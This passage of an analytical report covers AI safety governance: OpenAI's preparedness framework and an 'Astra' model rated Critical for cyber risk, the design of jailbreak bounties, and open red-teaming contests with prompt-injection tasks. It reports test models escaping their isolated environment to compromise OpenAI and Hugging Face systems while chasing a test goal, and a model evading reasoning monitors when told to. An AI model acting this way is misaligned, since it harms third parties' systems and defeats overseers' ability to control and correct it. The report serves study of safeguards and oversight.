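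For a model at the Critical level, waiting until release to add safeguards would be too late, because the model could cause harm without a public launch. OpenAI warns that a model with Critical hacking ability could be used against military or industrial systems, or against OpenAI's own infrastructure. A dishonest employee could direct such an attack, or the model could start one itself while trying to complete a task.

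The framework therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models. It was reasonable not to write detailed rules for models that nobody had seen, but the company will have to write them while a valuable, nearly finished model is on hold.

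### Several layers of protection

OpenAI can make three arguments that a model is safe from misuse: people can't get dangerous help from it, the company will catch them before they do too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse it. Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI describes in the model's system card, support all three.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests, and declines more of them from accounts that OpenAI considers risky | Someone may find a new jailbreak |
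| Real-time classifiers | Programs watch the model's internal activity and its messages, and can block an answer | They can miss harmful work and stop legitimate work |
| Account enforcement | OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them | It may act only after several attempts, and a banned user may open another account |
| Vetted access | Verified users get help that OpenAI withholds from others | A thief can take over a trusted account |

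A developer would rather defend its safeguards as a whole than any single layer, because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose one in ten of an attacker's attempts gets past the model's refusals, and a classifier misses one in ten of those. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in 100 succeeds. Over 20 attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success against refusals alone, but only 18% against both layers. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

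The independence assumption matters a lot. If the classifier shares some of the model's weaknesses and misses half of the attempts that get past the model, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In biology, OpenAI tries to avoid shared weaknesses by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources, which is a more credible goal than preventing them altogether. But a safety case that relies on several layers of safeguards can become hard to refute, because the company can answer the failure of one layer by pointing to the others. The best way to test it is to attack all the layers together. OpenAI did this with automated attackers before releasing Astra and found new jailbreaks that produced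 help with exploits. It then added protections against these, but the discovery shows that the combined safeguards could still be bypassed late in development.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's testing caused the kind of harm it was supposed to help prevent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were looking for ways to pass a test that included tasks none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

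Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Testers had left off many of the usual safeguards because the safeguards could have hidden what the models were able to do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Without these protections, safety depended heavily on keeping the test environment isolated, and the models broke out of it.

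Monitoring is different, because it need not make a model any less capable. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Developers run such tests because they don't yet know what a model can do, so the strength of the containment shouldn't depend on a guess about the result.

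OpenAI also had warnings that didn't depend on those monitors. A team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Two weeks later, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. It put the review under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026).

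OpenAI has since begun to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or is tested with tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company has also isolated its test environments more strongly, clarified who can stop a test or approve its restart, and begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

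When the monitors detect something worrying, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is in the most severe category, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors detect a problem. OpenAI wants severe alerts to shut down the work automatically in future.

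### Astra from August 7 to September 3

In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the incident.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the activities that fell short of new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI was right to act before it was sure, because a missed Critical model could have caused another breach, which would be worse than losing some time to a false alarm.

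OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18 and said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. The large run restarted on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI had reserved runs of this size for future versions of Astra, so the delay concerned those versions as well as the model it was about to release.

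On September 1, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The system card came out the same day as the model, so the public could not examine the detailed evidence beforehand.

The public version lacked the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of partners would get them. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified security workers.

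### What the refusal rates show

OpenAI's most quoted evidence for Astra's safeguards comes from a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity requests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The comparison still favours Astra because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. The effect is easier to see in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of one set of high-risk requests and Astra refused 97.3%. The older model would presumably do much better on attacks not designed to defeat it. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data.

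These rates also cover only the model's own refusals, without classifiers or account bans, so the share of attacks that succeed against the released product may differ from 8.5%. The 91.5% figure is not reassuring by itself, since a persistent attacker can try new approaches.

Another test used decoys based on the Hugging Face incident. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI revised the system card on September 9 to explain that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. The correction was necessary, particularly because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

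The main reason for doubt comes from OpenAI's own monitoring tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that the conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks restrictions less often overall. But the company had made this kind of monitoring a central protection after the incident, and its most capable model is harder to monitor this way.

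### The cost to defenders

Strong safeguards against hacking also obstruct people who protect computer systems. Defenders often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before their employer will treat the repair as urgent. In OpenAI's tests of tasks that required such a demonstration, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack simulations, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

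OpenAI admitted before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that false alarms could interrupt work unrelated to security, especially long tasks. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

Gradual access is sensible, but a small hospital's security staff probably need the help as much as a large bank's and are less likely to be among the first partners. If attackers get similar abilities from another model, each month of delay harms these defenders more. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing how long verified applicants wait and how often its safeguards stop legitimate work.

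### Did the framework work?

The case for the framework is that OpenAI set a threshold years in advance and acted when a model approached it. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* argues that the framework was designed for this situation, and that slowing a model is more meaningful than only documenting its risks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

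Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also saw the pause as a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman also warned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

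The Hugging Face incident is evidence against the framework. The models behind the breach did serious damage during development, but the framework's strictest rules for that stage apply only to Critical models, and Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. The two-week pause is weak evidence that preparedness tests can stop training, because it followed a security failure. The restrictions of August 7 are better evidence, because they followed directly from tests of Astra.

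OpenAI could say that it complied with the framework's instruction to halt development by specifying stricter controls on August 7 and pausing any work that didn't meet them. On that reading, work that already met the new controls never had to stop. But someone who read the framework in 2025 might have expected a complete halt while the company wrote a Critical standard and updated the framework, as it had said it expected to do before reaching this level. OpenAI instead described its new controls in a series of posts.

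The threshold was useful as a warning because it led OpenAI to treat Astra differently before anyone had proved what the model could do. The rules for what to do next were incomplete, and OpenAI wrote many of them under pressure. Its response was much better than ignoring the result, but it depended heavily on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

OpenAI partly admits this by planning to rewrite the framework. It wants the new version to reflect the environments in which future models work, and intends to involve outside organisations. Axios reports that OpenAI presented its new measures as both a reaction to the breach and part of a broader tightening of standards. The most useful change would be to set requirements for test environments regardless of a model's expected score. The new version should also include the Critical standard that was missing in 2025 and name the results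 that would block a model's release.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

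OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI defended its release of Astra by pointing to the strength of the safeguards and didn't rely on the clause.

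The company reasons that its safeguards do less good when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If anyone can download an unprotected model, refusing the same request mostly inconveniences honest users. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic made a related argument in February 2026 when it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause. It said the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while others raced ahead. In August, days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

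A critic quoted by Fortune welcomed the 2025 update overall but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The clause on rivals is open to that criticism because one competitor's bad decision can lower the standard for everyone. If five developers each release a model that raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 28%, although each could call its own contribution small. The promise to stay more protective than the rival adds little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI would also be judging the evidence itself, while standing to gain from a faster release.

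Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Under the framework, the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge this publicly, as it would under the clause, but it could state in each system card whether a competitor's release had changed the safeguards it required.

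## Designing a bounty for breaking misuse safeguards

After a company judges its safeguards good enough, it can pay outsiders to try to break them. OpenAI has done this for biological misuse since July 2025, and Anthropic has run similar bounties since 2024. The organiser has to choose which system people may attack and what counts as breaking it. It also has to set the reward, decide who may take part and what they may publish, and plan how to handle the reports.

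### The programmes so far

OpenAI published its 2025 bounty terms in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), followed in April 2026. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives its testing dates. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into the continuing private programme it runs now.

| System | Testing | Task | Main reward |
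|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From July 29, 2025 | Find one prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts |
| GPT-5 | From September 16, 2025 | The same, without prompting moderation | The same |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | April 28 to July 27, 2026 | Find one prompt that gets answers to five biosafety questions from a clean chat, without prompting moderation | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, raised to $50,000 on July 9 |
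| GPT-5.6 and later models | From July 9, 2026, with no end date | Find a universal jailbreak for a predefined set of biosafety questions | $50,000 |

None of these announcements gives the result of an earlier round, or even the number of people who took part. OpenAI originally promised $25,000 only to the first person to succeed with GPT-5.5, but with 18 days of testing left, it was still offering a reward for that model and doubled it. Perhaps nobody had won by then, or OpenAI had dropped the limit of one winner.

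Anthropic has published more about its bounties, which test constitutional classifiers. It trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The results below for the 2024 bounty and the public demonstration come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| Programme | What people attacked | Participation | Result | Reward |
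|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty, announced in 2024 | Prototype classifiers; ten questions | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 offered |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; eight questions about chemical weapons | 339 people, about 3,700 hours in seven days | Four entrants got all eight answers, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid |
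| Invited bounty, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not announced | Not announced | Up to $25,000 offered |
| Continuing bounty | Classifiers on the latest model; biological questions | Not announced | Not announced | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |

Anthropic (2025) noted that the May bounty had concluded and that participants would move to a new one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives the current terms. In 2026, the company also opened a separate channel for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5, but it did not announce reward amounts.

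### Which system people may attack

OpenAI's bounties cover products that the public can already use, so a successful attack is direct evidence of a real weakness, although a criminal may have found it first. Anthropic's bounties of 2024 and May 2025 tested classifiers before their release. This left time for repairs, but the system customers received could differ from the one tested.

A developer can make almost any safeguard look strong by letting it block nearly everything. Anthropic's prototype held up against 183 people who tried to break it, but it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The organiser should therefore publish how often the tested system refuses ordinary requests. Anthropic reported that its improved version raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points compared with the unguarded model, a difference that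 was not statistically significant, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

A narrow scope makes reports easier to reproduce, because everyone attacks the same software. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.5 bounty to Codex Desktop, its coding application. But an attacker can use whichever product has the weakest protection, so failing to find a jailbreak in one application is weak evidence that the others are safe. The organiser could offer most of the money for the product it worries about and a smaller sum for the same jailbreak in its other products.

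Developers can also choose between testing the whole product and testing one layer of its protection. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that an early variant of the model with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of genetic material, while variants with all their production safeguards refused every time. A bounty on the finished product would have missed that one layer had almost stopped working on this task. Giving outsiders a version with some protections removed is risky, so testing a single layer this way suits a few contracted specialists better than a large bounty.

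### What counts as a success

The main conditions in OpenAI's criterion are that one prompt must work on every question, from a clean chat, and, since September 2025, without triggering moderation.

The single-prompt requirement is meant to identify jailbreaks that an attacker could reuse. It becomes stricter as the number of questions increases. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, and its results on different questions are independent, it will pass a ten-question test about 11% of the time and a five-question test about 33% of the time. The GPT-5.5 bounty was therefore easier to win than the earlier ones if its five questions were as hard as the earlier ones, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI keeps the questions secret. Since even an unreliable prompt can pass if tried enough times, the rules should also fix how many attempts count, or require the prompt to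 work again when the company tries it.

Requiring a prompt to work in a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages, ensures that the prompt itself breaks the safeguards, without help from an hour of earlier discussion that nobody else could repeat exactly. The company can then test a submission by pasting in the prompt. But this rule excludes attacks that build up over a long conversation, which a real attacker could use. A separate, smaller prize for those attacks would be sensible, with the complete conversation as evidence.

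OpenAI doesn't define "without prompting moderation" in its public terms. It probably included the condition because it relies on detecting and banning people who misuse its models. If an attack produces an answer but also raises an alarm, only one of these safeguards has failed. That is much better than an undetected attack, but the alarm comes too late if the attacker has already read the answer and needs nothing else. Paying a smaller reward for attacks that set off an alarm would show how much the model reveals before anyone can respond.

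Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's prototype bounty asked only for a universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also have revealed worrying gaps. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, nobody got more than five of the ten answers. Five answers could still be serious if they covered the steps where a novice is most likely to get stuck. It is also a pity that OpenAI dropped its $10,000 prize for getting all the answers with several prompts, since anyone who does so has the same dangerous information as the winner of the main prize. OpenAI may still give smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion.

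The organiser also has to decide how detailed an answer must be. In the public demonstration, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each answer shared enough detail with one from a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected participants resubmitted their answers, but in a contest with one large prize even a rare error could change the winner, so a person should check the deciding cases.

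Without an agreed standard, people can argue about whether a jailbreak happened. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. A bounty with its own logs and a written standard for judging answers could have settled both points quickly.

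### What the reward is worth to an entrant

Suppose someone has a 20% chance of winning a $25,000 first prize and expects to spend 100 hours trying. The attempt is worth 0.2 × $25,000 = $5,000 on average, or $50 an hour, but the entrant earns nothing four times out of five.

The 20% has to be the chance of succeeding before anyone else. If ten equally skilled people each have a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Each person's chance of being first is a tenth of that, so the work is worth only $22 an hour. The table compares paying only the first person to succeed with paying for every valid finding, assuming that all the findings are different and that nobody reports one after the single prize has been won.

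| Rule | Each person's chance of being paid | Value of an hour's work | Company's average cost | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 for the first finding | 9% | $22 | $22,000 | 0.9 |
| $25,000 for every finding | 20% | $50 | $50,000 | 2 |
| $11,000 for every finding | 20% | $22 | $22,000 | 2 |

If the company pays a smaller sum for each jailbreak, it learns of twice as many for about the same money. Paying for every finding also gives people a reason to keep looking after the first success, when the company most needs to know whether there are others. Anthropic now pays this way, but only for jailbreaks it doesn't already know about, so someone who finds one a day after another person may still get nothing.

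Entrants also have to trust the judge. Anthropic decides payments at its "sole criteria and discretion", on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. If an entrant thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will reject a valid finding, expected pay of $50 an hour falls to $35. Publishing the grading scale, but not the questions, would reduce this expected loss at no cost.

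OpenAI's bounty for ordinary software flaws has features that would suit misuse bounties. According to Pogorelec, it pays more for high-quality reports and gives larger bonuses to regular contributors. When the company raised its rewards in November 2026, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, which gives researchers who expect a rise less reason to hold back a finding until it comes. The basic reward for an exceptional software flaw goes up to $100,000, twice what OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak in biology, so someone who can find either has a financial reason to look for software flaws.

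Money isn't the only motive. Anthropic opened its public demonstration without any prize. Two days later it offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first entrant to get all eight answers, and it eventually paid another $25,000 to two other successful entrants. The prizes still came to only about $15 per hour of participants' time. Many probably took part for the challenge or the recognition, and Anthropic published the winners' names. A private bounty has to pay more to attract the same people, because it offers them much less recognition.

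### Who may take part

OpenAI invites testers from its own list and considers applications from others. In 2025 it asked applicants for their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. Anthropic also selects its participants. According to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company started by invitation so that it could refine its process and reply to reports promptly.

Safety is a good reason to select participants. They see a list of questions that the company considers dangerous, and those who succeed get detailed answers and a method they could use again. In an open contest, anyone who wanted that information could enter and be paid for obtaining it. Selection also reduces the number of worthless reports that staff have to read.

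Applications that ask for an affiliation favour people with respectable jobs, but other people can also be good at breaking models. Anthropic's public demonstration attracted nearly twice as many people as its invited bounty, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The two events used different systems and questions, so this doesn't prove that open entry caused the difference, but it shows that a company can hold an open contest on a sensitive subject if it chooses the questions carefully. A developer could sensibly run an open round with milder questions, then admit the best entrants to the private round whatever their affiliation.

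People who aren't selected have few paid alternatives at OpenAI. Its public Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to DIGIT, but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from it and refers researchers to the private campaigns. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak by accident should be able to report it and be paid without first passing a selection process. Otherwise, the company is relying on their goodwill. Anthropic at least accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people have seen on social media or public forums.

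### What participants may publish

Participants in OpenAI's biology bounties sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe the questions, the classifiers, the models or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

Keeping the jailbreak secret is easy to defend, since other people could reuse or adapt it. The questions are also sensitive, because together they indicate which parts of a weapons project the company thinks are hardest.

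These arguments don't apply to the number of participants, the hours they worked, how many valid reports arrived or how long the repairs took. Anthropic published the first two figures and the outcome for both the 2024 bounty and the demonstration, with no obvious harm. When a company keeps such figures secret, the agreement protects its reputation as well as the public. Outsiders can't tell from the company's announcement whether nobody seriously attempted the bounty or people broke the safeguards every week.

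Independent researchers can complain more freely than members of Anthropic's bounty. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that one researcher shared two jailbreaks with Anthropic and was told that they were "resolved". By his account, the same prompts still worked when he retried one of the jailbreaks shortly before the company sold shares to the public, and Anthropic didn't answer his later messages. A bounty member would need the company's permission to describe such an experience.

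Researchers who report software vulnerabilities can usually publish them after a set deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the more serious vulnerabilities and to 45 for the rest. The company's jailbreak bounty has no comparable date after which participants may speak. A fixed date for publishing complete jailbreaks would be dangerous, since a developer may not be able to block every variation by then. But a bounty could safely set a date after which participants may say that they reported a universal jailbreak, when they reported it, and whether it still works, while keeping the method secret.

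### Legal protection for researchers

To test a misuse safeguard, a researcher has to ask an AI model for help that the company's terms of service forbid. This can look like an attack to the company's monitors. A researcher acting in good faith could lose an account they need for work, or even face legal action. A bounty permits this testing, but only for the people and systems it covers.

Anthropic gives its participants free access to a separate version of the model, which they may use only for authorised tests. This makes testers easy to distinguish from attackers. OpenAI requires applicants to have existing ChatGPT accounts, and its public terms for the biology bounties do not promise protection from bans or lawsuits, although the agreements participants sign may. That promise should be public, because people decide whether to apply before they see the agreement.

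Longpre and colleagues, who built the FLARE-AI reporting tool, have long argued that protection should extend beyond invited testers. They want developers to promise that researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules will face neither legal action nor account suspension. They have also proposed standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. Such a system would have been useful for the two techniques in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which affected several AI services.

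Deciding who counts as a researcher is difficult, because a criminal caught by the monitors would claim to be one. If the developer decides alone, it can withhold protection from its critics. Clear conditions would help with both problems. Researchers could be required to register before testing, stay within a stated subject, report findings promptly and share dangerous answers with nobody else. If they registered with an independent body, the developer could check that a suspicious account belonged to a tester without choosing the testers itself. Restricting testing to people the developer has vetted would still be reasonable for the most dangerous biological questions.

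### How long to run it

Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days of Anthropic's seven-day demonstration, but four entrants did in the last two. If the demonstration had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have announced that 339 people had failed.

The length of a bounty is a poor measure of the effort put into it, though. Participants put more hours into the demonstration in a week than into the prototype bounty in two months. An organiser could set a minimum number of skilled hours as well as a closing date, and extend the bounty if too few people take part.

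A bounty that runs for a fixed period before release lets the company change its mind, provided there is time to act on what people find. Anthropic's bounty of May 2025 was due to run until May 18, and on May 22 the company moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. That schedule would have left only a few days to fix and retest anything reported at the end. A continuous bounty covers new models as they appear and lets people report a jailbreak at any time, but it has no natural moment for publishing results, a problem that publishing quarterly figures would solve.

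### Sorting the reports

As with software flaws, staff have to reproduce each reported jailbreak, judge how much harm it could enable, and send it to someone who can fix it. OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort reports to its public bounty for safety problems, and they can move reports between the safety and security programmes, so outsiders don't have to guess which team is responsible for a problem.

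Judging how much harm a bypass could cause is the hardest part. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged the government to adopt a predictable process for assessing such risks.

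Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic says assessors consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. Assessors can raise the combined score if it seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

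A scale like this would help a company decide which report to deal with first, but it would be a poor basis for rewards. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating. The same safeguard failure could therefore earn a large reward this year and nothing next year, only because other tools had improved. It would still reveal a weakness that someone might later use to get more dangerous help. The draft also gives the lowest score for ease of discovery when a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential. That score is too low, because someone else may find the method independently.

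### Repair and retest

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the safeguards before and after the change. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A company should measure how many more harmless requests each fix blocks, because a long series of successful bounties could otherwise leave it with a model that defenders and scientists can't use.

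A retest that only repeats the reported prompt is too easy to pass. The person who found the jailbreak is often the best person to look for variations. The company could hold back part of the reward to pay them for a few days of that work after the repair. The company should then keep the prompt and its variations and run them against every later version of the model. This automatic check would catch the failure that iGuRu.gr described, in which the original wording apparently still worked.

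Developers can fix safeguards quickly when they and the testers work toward the same release date. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026, and received updated versions on November 6. The updated variant without classifiers refused every request in the test the earlier variant had failed. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the model's release, and then published the weakness and the result of the retest.

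## Running an open red-teaming competition

Unlike a vetted bounty, an open competition usually targets several companies' models. Everyone works on the same tasks, so organisers can compare the models as well as rank the entrants. Because anyone can enter, most tasks are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. For example, entrants might try to get an AI agent to reveal an invented patient's records.

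The table compares four competitions. The figures in all but the last column come from the organisers' slides for the *Generative Red Team Challenge* at the DEF CON hacking conference, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Those in the last column come from OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) and MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

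| | DEF CON, 2023 | Gray Swan agent challenge, spring 2025 | Gray Swan injection arena, late 2025 | OpenAI gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 22 | 13 | 1 |
| Tasks | 21 | 44 | 41 | Entrants chose, within nine topics |
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 | More than 5,900 |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | 1.8 million | About 272,000 | No count |
| Results | 2,702 accepted entries | More than 62,000 successes | 8,648 successes | More than 600 entries |
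| Prizes | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | $171,800 | $40,000 | $500,000 |

### DEF CON in 2023

The DEF CON exercise was the first public red-teaming event of its kind, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an account from the White House science office. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight developers that supplied models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The event lasted two and a half days, and about 2,500 people were queueing before the doors opened.

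Most of the 21 tasks concerned false information, bias or privacy. Entrants could choose which tasks to attempt. They had 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and 1,668 about getting a model to do a sum wrong, but only 275 about misinformation on citizens' rights. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false claims about the law.

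The total of 2,702 accepted entries therefore depends heavily on which tasks were popular and easy. A wrong sum can mislead someone, but a preparedness team learns almost nothing from it about catastrophic misuse. This wasn't really a failure of the event, which linked its tasks to a US government blueprint for people's rights and gave many members of the public their first chance to test a model. But a competition meant to find severe risks would fail with such results, so its organisers should offer many more points for the hard tasks.

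CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's event at DEF CON as "less flashy and more procedural". Entrants looked for systematic flaws in one open model, OLMo, rather than single prompts that produced a bad answer. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's public documentation. This format produces fewer findings, but each one comes with a proposed correction.

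### Gray Swan's agent competitions

Gray Swan ran its 2025 challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6. The targets were agents with simulated tools, and the organisers added new tasks each week. Entrants could attack an agent directly in conversation or use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. They succeeded against every model on every task. Gray Swan (2025) reported that attacks succeeded in 1.47% of conversations with the most resistant model and 6.49% of those with the least resistant.

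In its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, Gray Swan gave half of the prize money, $86,000, to the people who broke the most combinations of model and task. Another $45,000 was shared in proportion to the number of successes, $25,800 rewarded the first person to defeat a model on all of a week's tasks, and $5,000 went to newcomers. Gray Swan sensibly reserved the last $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the agents refused.

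The rankings rewarded coverage and speed more than originality. A success counted once for each entrant, model and task, so anyone with a working method had a reason to try it on every other combination. The top five entrants each finished with 924 successes, which equals 44 tasks times 21 models, so they had probably succeeded at every task on every model. Gray Swan ranked these five by speed. The top ten together had at least 8,955 successes, about 14% of the total.

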